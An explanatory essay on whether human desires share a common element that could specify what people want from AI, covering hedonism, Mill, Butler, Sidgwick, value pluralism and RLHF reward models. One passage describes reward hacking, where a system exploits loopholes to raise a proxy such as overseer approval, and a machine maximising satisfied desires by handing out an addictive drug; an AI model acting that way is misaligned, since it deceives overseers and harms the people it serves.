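# Is there a common element in human desires that could specify what people want from technology?

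## What the question asks

People want different things, such as a promotion, a quiet life, or a win for the local football club. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether such wants have anything in common, and many have answered that they all serve happiness. The question also became practical when companies began to build AI systems that act on people's behalf, because the builders need some statement of what such a system should achieve. If all human desires shared an element that someone could define, the definition might serve as that statement. Without a shared element, designers must find another way to deal with conflicting wants.

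Suppose an overworked mother asks the AI assistant that manages her calendar and errands to give her what she wants from the coming week. She has said she wants to finish a report for work, go to the gym three times and bake for the school fair. She sleeps five hours a night. Her father is unwell, and she has not visited him for months.

If "what she wants" means pleasure, the assistant should order dinner in, postpone the report and keep her evenings free for the television series she loves. If it means her stated wishes, the assistant should schedule the report, the gym and the baking, and she will still sleep five hours. If it means her needs, the plan should start with sleep, include the dental appointment she keeps putting off and leave out the school fair. If it means what she would endorse after calm thought, the week may look different again, because she might decide that the report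 and the gym can wait and spend Saturday with her father. The assistant cannot carry out all of these plans because they compete for the same hours. Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has the same ambiguity. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 alignment papers and found that researchers often use words such as "intentions", "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, although the philosopher Iason Gabriel had already separated them.

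### Why do you want that?

Wanting something is a state of mind that tends to show itself in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a person who wants tea will typically make some, enjoy the thought of it and find her mind returning to it. Philosophers dispute which of these tendencies makes the state a desire, and the most widely held theory is that it is the tendency to act.

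Many desires depend on other desires. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, showed this by asking an imaginary man why he exercises. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain. He could also say that he needs health to do his job, that he does his job for money, and that money buys pleasure. He can give no further reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume argued that such reasons cannot go back forever. If people wanted each thing only for the sake of something else, nothing would start the chain, so they must want something for its own sake.

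An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, like the man's desire to avoid pain. An instrumental desire is a desire for something only because it leads to something else, like his desire for money. A person can also want something both for its own sake and for what it leads to. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such a desire as intrinsic, since it is at least partly for the thing itself.

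Philosophers also distinguish instrumental desires from realizer desires, which are desires for an instance of something else the person wants. If the mother wants to be a good daughter, visiting her father is an instance of being one rather than a step towards it. An assistant that mistook her wish to visit for an instrumental desire might look for an easier means and pay a stranger to go instead.

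Hume's argument shows that each chain stops, but not that all chains stop at the same place. One paragraph later, he adds virtue to the things that people find desirable for their own sake. Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain. Their opponents think that many people also want other things for their own sake, such as the welfare of their children, the success of a sports team or the end of injustice.

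### Four meanings of "a common element"

Someone who claims that human desires have a common element may have any of four claims in mind.

- A common object is one thing that all intrinsic desires are for, such as happiness.
- A common scale is one measure that ranks all of a person's desires against each other, whatever they are for.
- A shared list consists of several things that nearly all people want for their own sake.
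- A common cause is one process, such as natural selection or reward learning, that produced all desires.

People slide easily from one of these claims to another, but each can be true while the other three are false.

If everybody ultimately wants only pleasure, their desires have a common object but no shared list, because a list needs several items. There may be no common scale either. An old objection to hedonism is that no single strand of pleasantness runs through everything people enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this objection with eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo. A person could pursue only enjoyment and still be unable to tell how much of one kind would make up for losing another. The desire for pleasure also need not have the same origin in everyone, since some people might be born with it and others acquire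 it.

To put her desires on a common scale, a person only needs to be able to compare them. She might rank her daughter's health above a clean kitchen, a clean kitchen above a concert, and so on through everything she cares about, even if none of these things serves a further end. Decision theorists derive the strength of preferences from such rankings without assuming anything about what the preferences are for. Her neighbour may be just as consistent and care about none of the same things. Each person's desires may also come from many sources. Some may be inborn, some taught, and some, if the philosopher Michael Smith is right, produced by reasoning about what a rational person would want.

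People could share a list of desires without having any way to weigh them against each other. Nearly everyone might want company, health and knowledge for their own sake, without being able to say how much company would make up for losing a year of health. The three desires might also have no single underlying element, and the desire for health might be innate while schools teach the desire for knowledge.

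The claim that human desires have a common cause is the one people most often confuse with the claim that they have a common object. Timothy Schroeder, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that people acquire new intrinsic desires through reward-based learning. When something regularly comes before the satisfaction of an existing desire, people come to want that thing for its own sake. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence tends to precede both, so in time the child wants her presence for its own sake, whether or not it has noticed the connection. In different surroundings, the same process might leave one adult devoted to an ice hockey team and another to chamber music. The process needs some desires to start from, so a complete account would have to add another process, perhaps natural selection, that supplied them. One process could therefore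 lie behind every human desire even if the desires had no common object, could not be placed on a common scale, and did not form a list that everyone shares. Even if reward learning made someone a hockey fan, what he wants is for his team to win, not "reward".

### What people want, what is good for them, and what a machine should pursue

If one of the four claims were true, it would be a fact about what people want. It would not settle what is good for people or what a machine ought to do in response.

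Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. What a person wants can differ from what would make her life go well because she knows too little. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on well-being, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives are like, so he stays, though his life might go better outside. People also care about things beyond their own lives, so much of what they desire seems to have no bearing on their own welfare. This is a difficulty for the view that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett begins to answer it by asking for whose sake a person has the desire. A parent can want her child to win an award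 for the child's sake or for her own.

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's 1984 division, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonist theories equate well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the mother's week goes well exactly to the extent that it feels good to her.

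Desire-satisfaction theories equate well-being with actually getting what one wants. On this view, an athlete who wants an Olympic gold medal gains nothing if someone tricks her into believing she has won it.

According to objective-list theories, several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Some defenders use human nature or basic needs to explain why these things belong on the list, while others hold that the items have nothing in common except that each makes a life better.

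A hedonist about well-being need not be a psychological hedonist, since she can believe that only pleasure is good for people while accepting that they want many other things. Similarly, an objective list of what is good for people differs from a list of what they all want, because something could be good for everyone even if hardly anyone wants it.

Even a correct theory of well-being would not tell a machine how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article points out that such a theory has no direct moral implications, since someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and also believe that nobody may interfere with how another adult lives. If the assistant knew for certain that the mother would be better off without her job, it would still have no right to resign for her. Other people also have claims. Shen and colleagues give the example of a person who has an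 interest in stealing. That interest does not entitle him to steal, and presumably does not entitle him to a machine's help either.

### Four tests for a specification

A specification states what a system should achieve, precisely enough to build or train the system from it. A common element in human desires could be real and philosophically important but still useless as a specification. To be useful, it must determine what the system should do, people must be able to measure it and compare it between individuals, and it must remain an accurate account of what people want even when a system optimizes strongly for it.

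Telling the system what to do means choosing one plan over another. A common cause helps little, because knowing that learning or evolution gave the mother her desires does not decide between the gym and the visit to her father. A shared list helps more, but only until two items conflict. A list that includes both friendship and health does not settle whether to have dinner with an old friend on Thursday or get an early night.

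Pleasure has long been hard to measure because it is inside people's heads. Partly for this reason, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from choices and which are then called revealed preferences. But choices are also an imperfect measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire describes an adult who is less ready to do something for a child when sleepy or in low spirits, but who wants the child's welfare as much as before. An assistant that judged a mother's love for her children by how she acts when she is tired would therefore get it wrong.

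When the assistant plans for the whole household, it must weigh the mother's free evening against her son's football practice, which requires comparing desires between people. A common scale, as defined above, covers only one person's desires. Even if the mother and son each have a scale that ranks everything they care about, there may be no rate for converting her units into his.

The element must also remain a correct guide to what people want when a system pursues it hard, a requirement that is less familiar outside computing. Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Shen and colleagues mention the approval of human overseers as a typical proxy, and describe how a system can find loopholes that raise the measured quantity in ways nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming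 or reward hacking. A thought experiment of Parfit's shows that desire satisfaction has the same problem. A drug gives no pleasure, but it causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and the supply is free and unlimited. Someone who takes it has one more strong desire satisfied every day of her life. A machine instructed to maximise the total of satisfied desires could therefore succeed by handing out such a drug. Few people would want that done to them, even if the machine measured their satisfied desires with perfect accuracy.

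### How human comparisons become a single score

Developers of AI systems already reduce human judgements to one number, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 for A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons determine only these differences, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to every score would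 change nothing. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early example from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour to train systems for Atari games and simulated robots.

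Preference data still go into current models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the larger Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training material. It does not specify whether the preferences came from people or other models.

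*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that giving each answer one score for everybody assumes a shared human intuition that developers can recover by asking enough people. Under that assumption, the people who compare answers are interchangeable, and when two of them disagree, at least one has made a mistake. The method has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Where they disagree because they value different things, the reward model's scores are a compromise that depends on who made the comparisons and how the developers combined them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

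Training can also make a model almost always give an answer that only a slight majority of people prefer. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other, which corresponds to a split of about 52 to 48 among the people asked. With β at 1, the trained model is about 1.1 times as likely to give the higher-scoring answer as the other. With β at 50, it is about 148 times as likely, so it almost never gives the answer that nearly half of the people preferred.

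## Arguments that every desire serves one ultimate end

Most philosophers who have looked for a common element in human desires have looked for an object that all desires share, usually pleasure or some form of fulfilment.

### Aristotle on where desires stop

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, begins with the way activities serve one another. Bridle-makers work for the sake of riding, and riding serves military strategy, which aims at victory. He argues that such a series must stop somewhere. On a common reading, his argument has five steps:

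1. People want some things for the sake of other things.
2. If they wanted everything for the sake of something else, the series would never end, and desire would be "empty and vain".
3. Desire is not empty and vain.
4. Therefore every chain of desires ends in something that people want for its own sake.
5. Therefore there is one thing that people want for its own sake, and they want everything else for the sake of it.

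Steps 1 to 4 resemble Hume's argument about the man who exercises. Step 5 does not follow from them. It commits a quantifier shift, moving from "every chain has some end" to "some single end belongs to every chain". The same mistake would take us from "every person has a mother" to "one woman is everybody's mother". If a woman's desires end in three different things, such as her children's welfare, music and her good name, then steps 1 to 4 are true of her and step 5 is false.

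Aristotle may not have made this mistake. He wrote that *if* people want everything else for the sake of one end, that end is the chief good, and he later allowed that there might be several. He argued that happiness is the chief good because it passes two further tests. First, people must always choose the chief good for itself and never for the sake of anything else. People would choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness, and nobody chooses happiness for the sake of honour. Second, the chief good must be self-sufficient, meaning that it alone makes life desirable and lacking in nothing.

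Many readers take the test of self-sufficiency to mean that happiness is an inclusive end, a whole with many goods as its parts. Aristotle says that happiness cannot be one good among others, because if it were, adding even the smallest good to it would produce something better. That makes sense if happiness already contains the other goods. A person can want music for its own sake and as part of a happy life, just as she can want soup for its own sake and as part of a dinner. On this reading, the woman with three stopping places is not a counterexample to step 5, because her one end contains all three.

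This reply rescues the argument, but it leaves "happiness" with very little content. If the woman wants happiness, she wants certain things for their own sake and wants them to fit together in one life. Someone who hopes to help her still needs to know what those things are and which should give way when they conflict, and some philosophers deny that such goods have any common measure. Aristotle noticed part of the problem. He wrote that nearly everyone agrees the highest good is happiness, but they disagree about what happiness is, and the same man may identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Arguing against Plato's followers, he also denied that honour, wisdom and pleasure are all good in the same way, and he concluded that the good is not "some common element answering to one Idea".

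Other readers think Aristotle had a single supreme activity in mind. He defined the human good as activity of the soul in accordance with virtue and added that, if there are several virtues, it accords with "the best and most complete". This would give happiness a definite content. But Aristotle reached the definition by asking what is peculiar to human beings, not by observing what they want. He settled on the use of reason because plants also grow and animals also perceive. He thought most people prefer a life of enjoyment. On this reading, he describes what is best for people, which may differ from what they desire.

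### Bentham and Mill on pleasure

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham named a much more definite end in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He wrote that pain and pleasure are mankind's "two sovereign masters" and determine both what people do and what they ought to do. If he was right, human desires have a common object. Bentham also treated a person's interest as the sum of her pleasures less her pains, and a community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. His theory therefore also assumes that pleasures and pains can be measured on a common scale, both within one person and across people.

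Bentham asserted the psychological claim more than he argued for it. The claim also needs narrowing, because people sometimes fail to do what they are most drawn to, and a person who steps under a shower expecting warmth may scald herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, a hedonist can accommodate such cases by claiming only that expected pleasure or displeasure is what motivates people, whether or not they act on the motive or get the pleasure. Hedonists can also make the weaker claim that pleasure and pain often influence behaviour, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such versions as uncontroversially true but not especially useful for philosophy.

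John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to supply the missing argument:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it.
2. Each person desires his or her own happiness.
3. Therefore happiness is desirable as an end.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness.
5. Therefore happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

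Critics have long objected to the first step, where Mill compares "desirable" with "visible". "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" usually means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring. This objection concerns what is good, but step 4 is the claim about human psychology, and it could be true even if the rest of the proof failed.

Mill knew that step 4 looks false, because people want things that nobody would ordinarily call happiness, such as virtue and money. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and that people want it for what it will buy. Over time, they can come to want money for itself because they associate it with everything it buys. They may care more about having it than about spending it, even while their other desires fade. Mill says that money has then changed from a means to happiness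 into "part of" it, and he says the same of power, fame and virtue. He also counts music and health as ingredients of happiness, which people want for themselves rather than as means to it.

Whether this saves step 4 depends on what "happiness" means. Mill defined it as pleasure and the absence of pain. Money is not a feeling, so it cannot be part of anyone's pleasure, though the enjoyment of owning it can. If the miser ultimately wants that enjoyment, his desire is consistent with hedonism, but Mill can no longer say that the miser wants money for its own sake. Alternatively, "happiness" might mean everything that a person wants for its own sake. Money can then be part of happiness, but step 4 amounts to the claim that people want for their own sake only what they want for their own sake, which would be true no matter what they wanted.

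Mill also answered that a person who took no pleasure in virtue and felt no pain at lacking it would not desire it for itself. He claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact", and he expected careful self-observation to confirm this. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, pointed out in *Methods of Ethics* that these two positions are incompatible. If the two expressions name one fact, denying Mill's claim is a contradiction and there is nothing for observation to discover. Sidgwick traced the confusion to the word "pleasure". A man who does "as he pleases" does what he chooses, and if "pleasant" means only "attractive to the will" in this way, people always desire what is pleasant by definition. If pleasure is a kind of feeling, the claim is a factual one about human beings and may be false.

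Mill's account of how people come to desire money suggests that desires share a cause more than that they share an object. It describes how one process, association with earlier pleasures, might produce desires for very different things, much as Schroeder's reward learning does. Sidgwick doubted that desires share even this cause. He found no evidence that people's earliest impulses all aimed at pleasure, and he thought that children, who reflect less than adults, act more on impulses towards things themselves rather than towards pleasure. He also argued that the origin of a desire does not settle what the desire now aims at.

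Mill also accepted that a person of settled virtue may act with no thought of pleasure, and may persist when the pains outweigh it. He attributed this to the will, which begins in desire but can continue from habit. This explains some cases that would otherwise count against his thesis, but it also makes desires harder to infer from behaviour. If people often choose from habit what they no longer desire, their revealed preferences may reflect only habit.

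### Butler's stone

More than a century before Mill's proof, the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* that people do not always pursue their own enjoyment. He distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for external things such as food, esteem, revenge or the good of a friend. He argued that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones, so the pleasure of getting something depends on first wanting it. On his view, a creature that wanted only its own happiness could not become happy, because it would have no other desires to satisfy.

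According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Butler's arguments are a large part of why most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people always act from self-interest. Psychological hedonism is one form of this view. But Butler's argument proves less than many of these philosophers have supposed, because some pleasures need no earlier desire. A cool breeze or a colourful sunset can delight someone who had no desire for either. Butler can allow for this by claiming only that *some* pleasures depend on an earlier desire.

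The philosopher Elliott Sober found a more serious gap in Butler's argument, which *Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) examines in detail. Suppose a friend persuades a woman that she would enjoy birdwatching. She takes it up expecting pleasure, and soon wants very much to see a bittern. When she sees one she is thrilled, which she would not have been without that desire. Butler is right that her pleasure came after her desire and depended on it. A hedonist can still say that her *expectation* of pleasure produced the desire. Pleasure is different from the expectation of pleasure, so Butler's premise does not show that anyone wants a thing without first expecting to enjoy it.

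The Scottish judge Lord Kames had made a version of the argument that might close this gap. He claimed that the expectation must also come after the desire, since a person with no desire to do a kind deed has no gratification to expect from it. Tilley replies that people can expect to enjoy something they do not yet want, because someone they trust recommends it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed before.

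Butler's premise still undermines the common inference that, because getting what one wants feels good, the good feeling must have been the goal. The birdwatcher's thrill is no evidence for this, because we would expect the same thrill if she simply wanted to see the bird. Tilley argues that the premise also blocks a subtler version of the inference, which is not offered as a strict proof.

The best position left to the hedonist is that people do desire food, fame and other people's happiness, but that all of these desires are instrumental and the only intrinsic desire is for one's own pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this position avoids Butler's and Hume's objections, but finds no good reason to believe it. Hedonists sometimes appeal to simplicity, since their theory explains every action by one kind of motive. But the encyclopedia points out that someone could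 also describe every action as an attempt to survive, to improve oneself or to live with integrity. These theories are as simple as hedonism, and they cannot all be true.

### The paradox of hedonism

Sidgwick argued that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim", and called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Before a game begins, an ordinary player does not care much about winning. She wants the excitement of a contest. To get it, she has to want to win, and this desire grows as she plays until victory becomes a keen pleasure. If she kept her mind on her own enjoyment throughout, she would enjoy the game less. Sidgwick thought the paradox held for business, study, art and most other active enjoyments, but hardly at all for passive pleasures of the senses.

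Sidgwick used the paradox as evidence that people have at least two kinds of desire. If wanting to enjoy the game gets in the way of wanting to win it, they cannot be the same desire. His second example was hunger, which is an impulse to eat. A gourmand also desires the pleasure of eating, and may therefore do things that make him hungrier. Sidgwick also observed that when people hear of someone's suffering, they can often end their own distress most easily by thinking about something else. They sometimes feel tempted to do this, and can tell the temptation apart from the wish to help.

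Sidgwick's evidence came mostly from introspection, and a hedonist can accept the paradox without giving up her theory. Sidgwick made much of this reply himself. He wrote that the pursuit of pleasure is self-limiting rather than futile. A person whose final aim is enjoyment can take up a sport, a friendship or a cause and let herself forget why she did so. This should not be hard, since people constantly lose sight of their ends while pursuing the means. In his view, the desire for pleasure and the desire for other things usually alternate in the mind, and any conflict between them tends to be brief.

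The hedonist and Sidgwick disagree about how to describe a desire that someone has cultivated for the pleasure it brings. Suppose a lonely man volunteers at a hospice because he hopes it will cheer him up, and after some months he cares about the patients. The hedonist says that he still ultimately wants to feel better, because he would never have acquired the new concern otherwise. For Sidgwick, a concern that began in self-interest can still be a desire for other people's good for their own sake. If he is right, the man now has an intrinsic desire for something other than his own pleasure. The origin of his concern doesn't settle the disagreement, but it would help to know whether he would still care about the patients if he stopped expecting any enjoyment from it.

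### "You must have enjoyed it"

Hedonists often deny that anyone could go on caring about something they expected to bring them no pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some apparent counterexamples: a soldier who chooses a painful death to save his comrades, a parent who wants a good start in life for his child's sake, and a dying woman who fights to stay alive despite knowing that she has much pain and little or no pleasure left. Hedonists can reply that the soldier may have expected a joyful afterlife or half a second of pride, that the parent may have enjoyed the thought of his own generosity, and that the dying woman may have secretly believed that some pleasure was left.

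The hedonist can keep making such replies indefinitely. If a volunteer says she enjoyed the work, he counts this in favour of the theory. If she says she hated it, he answers that she must have enjoyed doing her duty, or wanted to avoid feeling guilty. If she denies that too, he says the pleasure was unconscious. His only evidence for the pleasure is then that she acted, and he uses the pleasure to explain why she acted, so nothing she could do or report would count against the theory. Bentham took the same position when he wrote that every attempt to escape the rule of pleasure and pain only confirms it.

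An unfalsifiable theory is compatible with every possible observation, so it cannot predict whether the volunteer will come back next week or what she would do if someone offered her an equally pleasant afternoon at home. Butler had already noticed that anyone who stretches "self-love" to cover every action, on the grounds that each person acts on his own desires, will need new words to distinguish a man who coolly calculates his advantage from a man who ruins himself to save a friend.

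Sidgwick granted that the claim that people always unconsciously seek pleasure would be hard to disprove, because getting what one wants normally brings some pleasure. But he added that it is just as hard to prove. Once a theorist stops relying on what people are aware of wanting, he has no clear way to tell which of an action's many results was the goal. Sidgwick thought the survival of the individual or the species would then be a more reasonable guess than pleasure.

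Hedonism is falsifiable if a hedonist says in advance how she will measure expected pleasure and predicts that people will always choose the option with more of it. Philosophers and psychologists have looked for evidence against hedonism with Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine and with experiments on altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that even designing a study that separates what people want for itself from what they want for its effects would be a serious challenge. The unfalsifiable version of hedonism is useless to an engineer. If she is told to give people whatever pleases them, and "pleases" just means "moves them to choose", she can only go back to recording their choices.

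### Fulfilment of desires and fulfilment of capacities

Some people who reject hedonism say that everyone ultimately wants fulfilment. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth distinguished two of the word's meanings. Aspiration-fulfilment is getting what one most deeply wants, and capacity-fulfilment is making the best of one's abilities. People often achieve one without the other. A gifted mathematician may most deeply want to run a small café, and if she succeeds, her aspirations are fulfilled while her greatest talent goes unused.

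Aristotle understood happiness as the fulfilment of human capacities. He reasoned that a good flute-player is one who plays the flute well, so a good human life must consist in doing well whatever is distinctive of human beings. This is more specific than "getting what you want", but as a claim about desire it faces a counterexample in the café owner, who does not want to develop her mathematics. It also needs a way to choose among capacities, because people are capable of cruelty and deceit as well as reasoning and friendship, and nobody has time to develop every talent. Gewirth meant a person's *best* capacities, but deciding which are best requires a standard of value that the capacities do not provide.

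Everyone wants their desires satisfied, but this is true only because of what a desire is. A desire for rain, for example, is satisfied when it rains. Fulfilment of desires therefore seems to avoid these problems as an ultimate end, but it does not specify what anyone wants. A farmer who wants rain and a bride who wants sunshine both want their desires satisfied, and we cannot infer from this which weather either of them wants. The same would be true of any creature with desires, including one that wanted only to count blades of grass. An assistant told to "satisfy her desires" would still have to find out what they are.

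The statement becomes a substantial claim if it means that, besides wanting rain, the farmer also wants all his desires to be satisfied, whatever they are. That claim is often false. A smoker who is trying to give up wants the craving to go away, and a man who has fallen in love with his brother's wife may hope that nothing comes of it. People also usually want the thing itself rather than the satisfaction of the desire. A father whose daughter is ill wants her to recover, and he would not accept a pill that removed this wish as a substitute.

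### What a better-informed person would want

One response is to ask what people would want if they knew more, rather than what they actually want. Sidgwick considered a theory of this kind in *Methods of Ethics*. He observed that some conduct changes what people are inclined to desire, so a man may live contentedly until his death and never wish for something better. To deal with such cases, he wrote, one would have to define a person's good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. Twentieth-century philosophers developed this idea into what are now called informed-desire accounts.

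Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Brandt counts the desires that survive as rational. A man who wants to be a barrister only because he imagines daily courtroom drama might lose the desire after picturing the paperwork often enough.

Peter Railton changed the question from what a fully informed person would want for herself to what she would want her actual, less informed self to want. The two can differ. Someone who knew everything about a foreign city would not need a guidebook, but she would want her less informed self to buy one. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller who feels unwell craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids.

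Such accounts deal well with desires that rest on ignorance, but they do less to show that all desires serve the person who has them. Derek Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger on a train who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel sympathy and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and years later she is cured without your knowing it. Your desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. More information does not remove the difficulty, because you would still want her to recover if you knew every fact about her illness. The case is also direct evidence against the claim that people ultimately want only their own good, since you wanted her to recover for her sake and not for your own pleasure or fulfilment. It does not show that a machine should ignore your wish, because you might be glad of a machine that could help her.

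A different objection is that a person may have several informed selves who disagree. A mother deciding whether her son may cycle to school may no longer want him to go if she vividly pictures one road accident after another. If she first pictures his pride, his fitness and his friends riding beside him, she may want it more than before, even after she learns about the accidents. The facts are true in both cases, but the order and vividness with which people take in facts can change what they end up wanting. Some knowledge also comes only from living a certain way. Ten years in a monastery and ten years in a jazz band would teach a person different things, and each would change the person who was supposed to compare them.

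A defender could require the information to be balanced, but someone would then have to decide how many accidents weigh as much as a happy ride with friends, and facts alone do not settle that. Even if each person had exactly one informed self, the procedure does not guarantee that different people's informed desires would agree. The farmer and the bride could know everything about the weather and still want different things from it. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, faces the same difficulty.

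## Arguments that people want several irreducible things

If the farmer and the bride would still want different weather after learning everything about it, their desires may serve no single end. Many philosophers are value pluralists, who hold that several things are valuable for their own sake and that none of them reduces to another. They usually defend this as a claim about what is valuable rather than about what people want. Value monists hold that only one thing is ultimately valuable, and that friendship, knowledge and other things matter because they contribute to it. According to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, Bentham, Mill and other well-known philosophers assumed monism, and pluralism became the dominant view only fairly recently.

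### Berlin, Ross and Frankena

Isaiah Berlin, a British historian of ideas, claimed that liberty and equality fundamentally conflict. For example, a government gives up some equality if it lets rich parents buy their children a better education, and some liberty if it forbids this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes Berlin as content to accept that people sometimes cannot make a reasoned choice between such values. A pluralist of this kind can still hold that liberty and equality are valuable for everyone, including people who care about only one of them, so the view is not relativism.

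W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher, was a pluralist about duties. He thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, which can't be derived from any common element. Each is "prima facie", meaning it binds a person unless a weightier duty overrides it. Suppose the overworked mother has promised to bake for the school fair, and her father's condition worsens the same day. On Ross's view she should go to her father, but she owes the school an apology because the promise still has some moral weight.

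The American philosopher William Frankena came closer to describing what people want. He listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. This is a shared list in the sense defined earlier. Frankena arrived at it by reflection rather than a survey, and a hedonist would say that people want the other items for the sake of pleasure.

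In *Complexity of value*, an article on AI alignment that quotes Frankena's list in full, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a way to test that reply. Suppose someone claims that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. A little more freedom often makes a person happier. But a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would try to produce as much of it as possible, and the best way might be to keep many brains in permanent bliss, with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to that outcome seems to want freedom for some reason besides happiness. However, the test depends on people's reactions to a situation that nobody has experienced, and those reactions may be unreliable.

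### If one thing is all that matters, why regret the other?

Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued for pluralism from the experience of regret:

1. If only one value mattered, the better of two options would simply contain more of it.
2. Someone who chose the better option would then have nothing to regret, because she would have more of the only thing that matters.
3. People can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly.
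4. Therefore more than one value matters.

Nobody who takes a £20 note instead of a £10 note misses the £10 note. But a woman who turns down a year of research abroad to look after her brother may be sure that she chose rightly and still feel the loss of that year, because his recovery is a different kind of thing and does not make up for it.

The monist Thomas Hurka rejects the second step. Suppose pleasure is the only value, and you can give either five units of it to Anna or ten to Ben. You should give Ben the ten, but you can still reasonably regret that Anna got nothing. One value can also come from different sources, so a person who chooses the more valuable pursuit of knowledge may miss the enjoyment she would have had elsewhere. Similarly, someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one scoop of chocolate may miss the chocolate, although she clearly prefers the vanilla.

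The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on pluralism describes a limit to Hurka's reply. If pleasure is all that matters morally, then giving Ben the ten units involved no moral loss, because the world contains more pleasure than it otherwise would. A monist can therefore explain why you feel sorry for Anna, but not why anyone should think, as Stocker and Williams did, that something of *moral* value was lost.

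Hurka's reply is also weaker when applied to desire than to value. If you regret that Anna went without, you wanted Anna to be happy, not just for there to be as much pleasure as possible. The reply shows that one value could lie behind both options, but it implies that the chooser wants two different things.

Monists explain why people seek variety in a similar way. A tenth doughnut adds less enjoyment than the first, so even a person who wants only enjoyment will stop eating and do something else. The philosopher James Griffin doubted that this explains every case. He thought that a well-informed person might prefer a certain amount of one thing to *any* amount of another, even if she never tired of the second.

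### Two careers and a small pay rise

Another argument concerns whether a person can put all her options on one scale. Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist. Suppose that neither career seems better to her. They might then be equally good, and Raz's argument tests this by adding a little money:

1. Neither the legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
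2. The legal career with an extra £1,000 a year is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra £1,000 is still not better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical career.
5. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good, even though neither is better.

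Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. If the careers were equally good, a small improvement to one would settle the choice, just as adding a coin to one of two balanced bags tips the scales. But an extra £1,000, though worth having, is not enough to decide whether someone should be a lawyer. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions that concern preferences go back to the 1950s.

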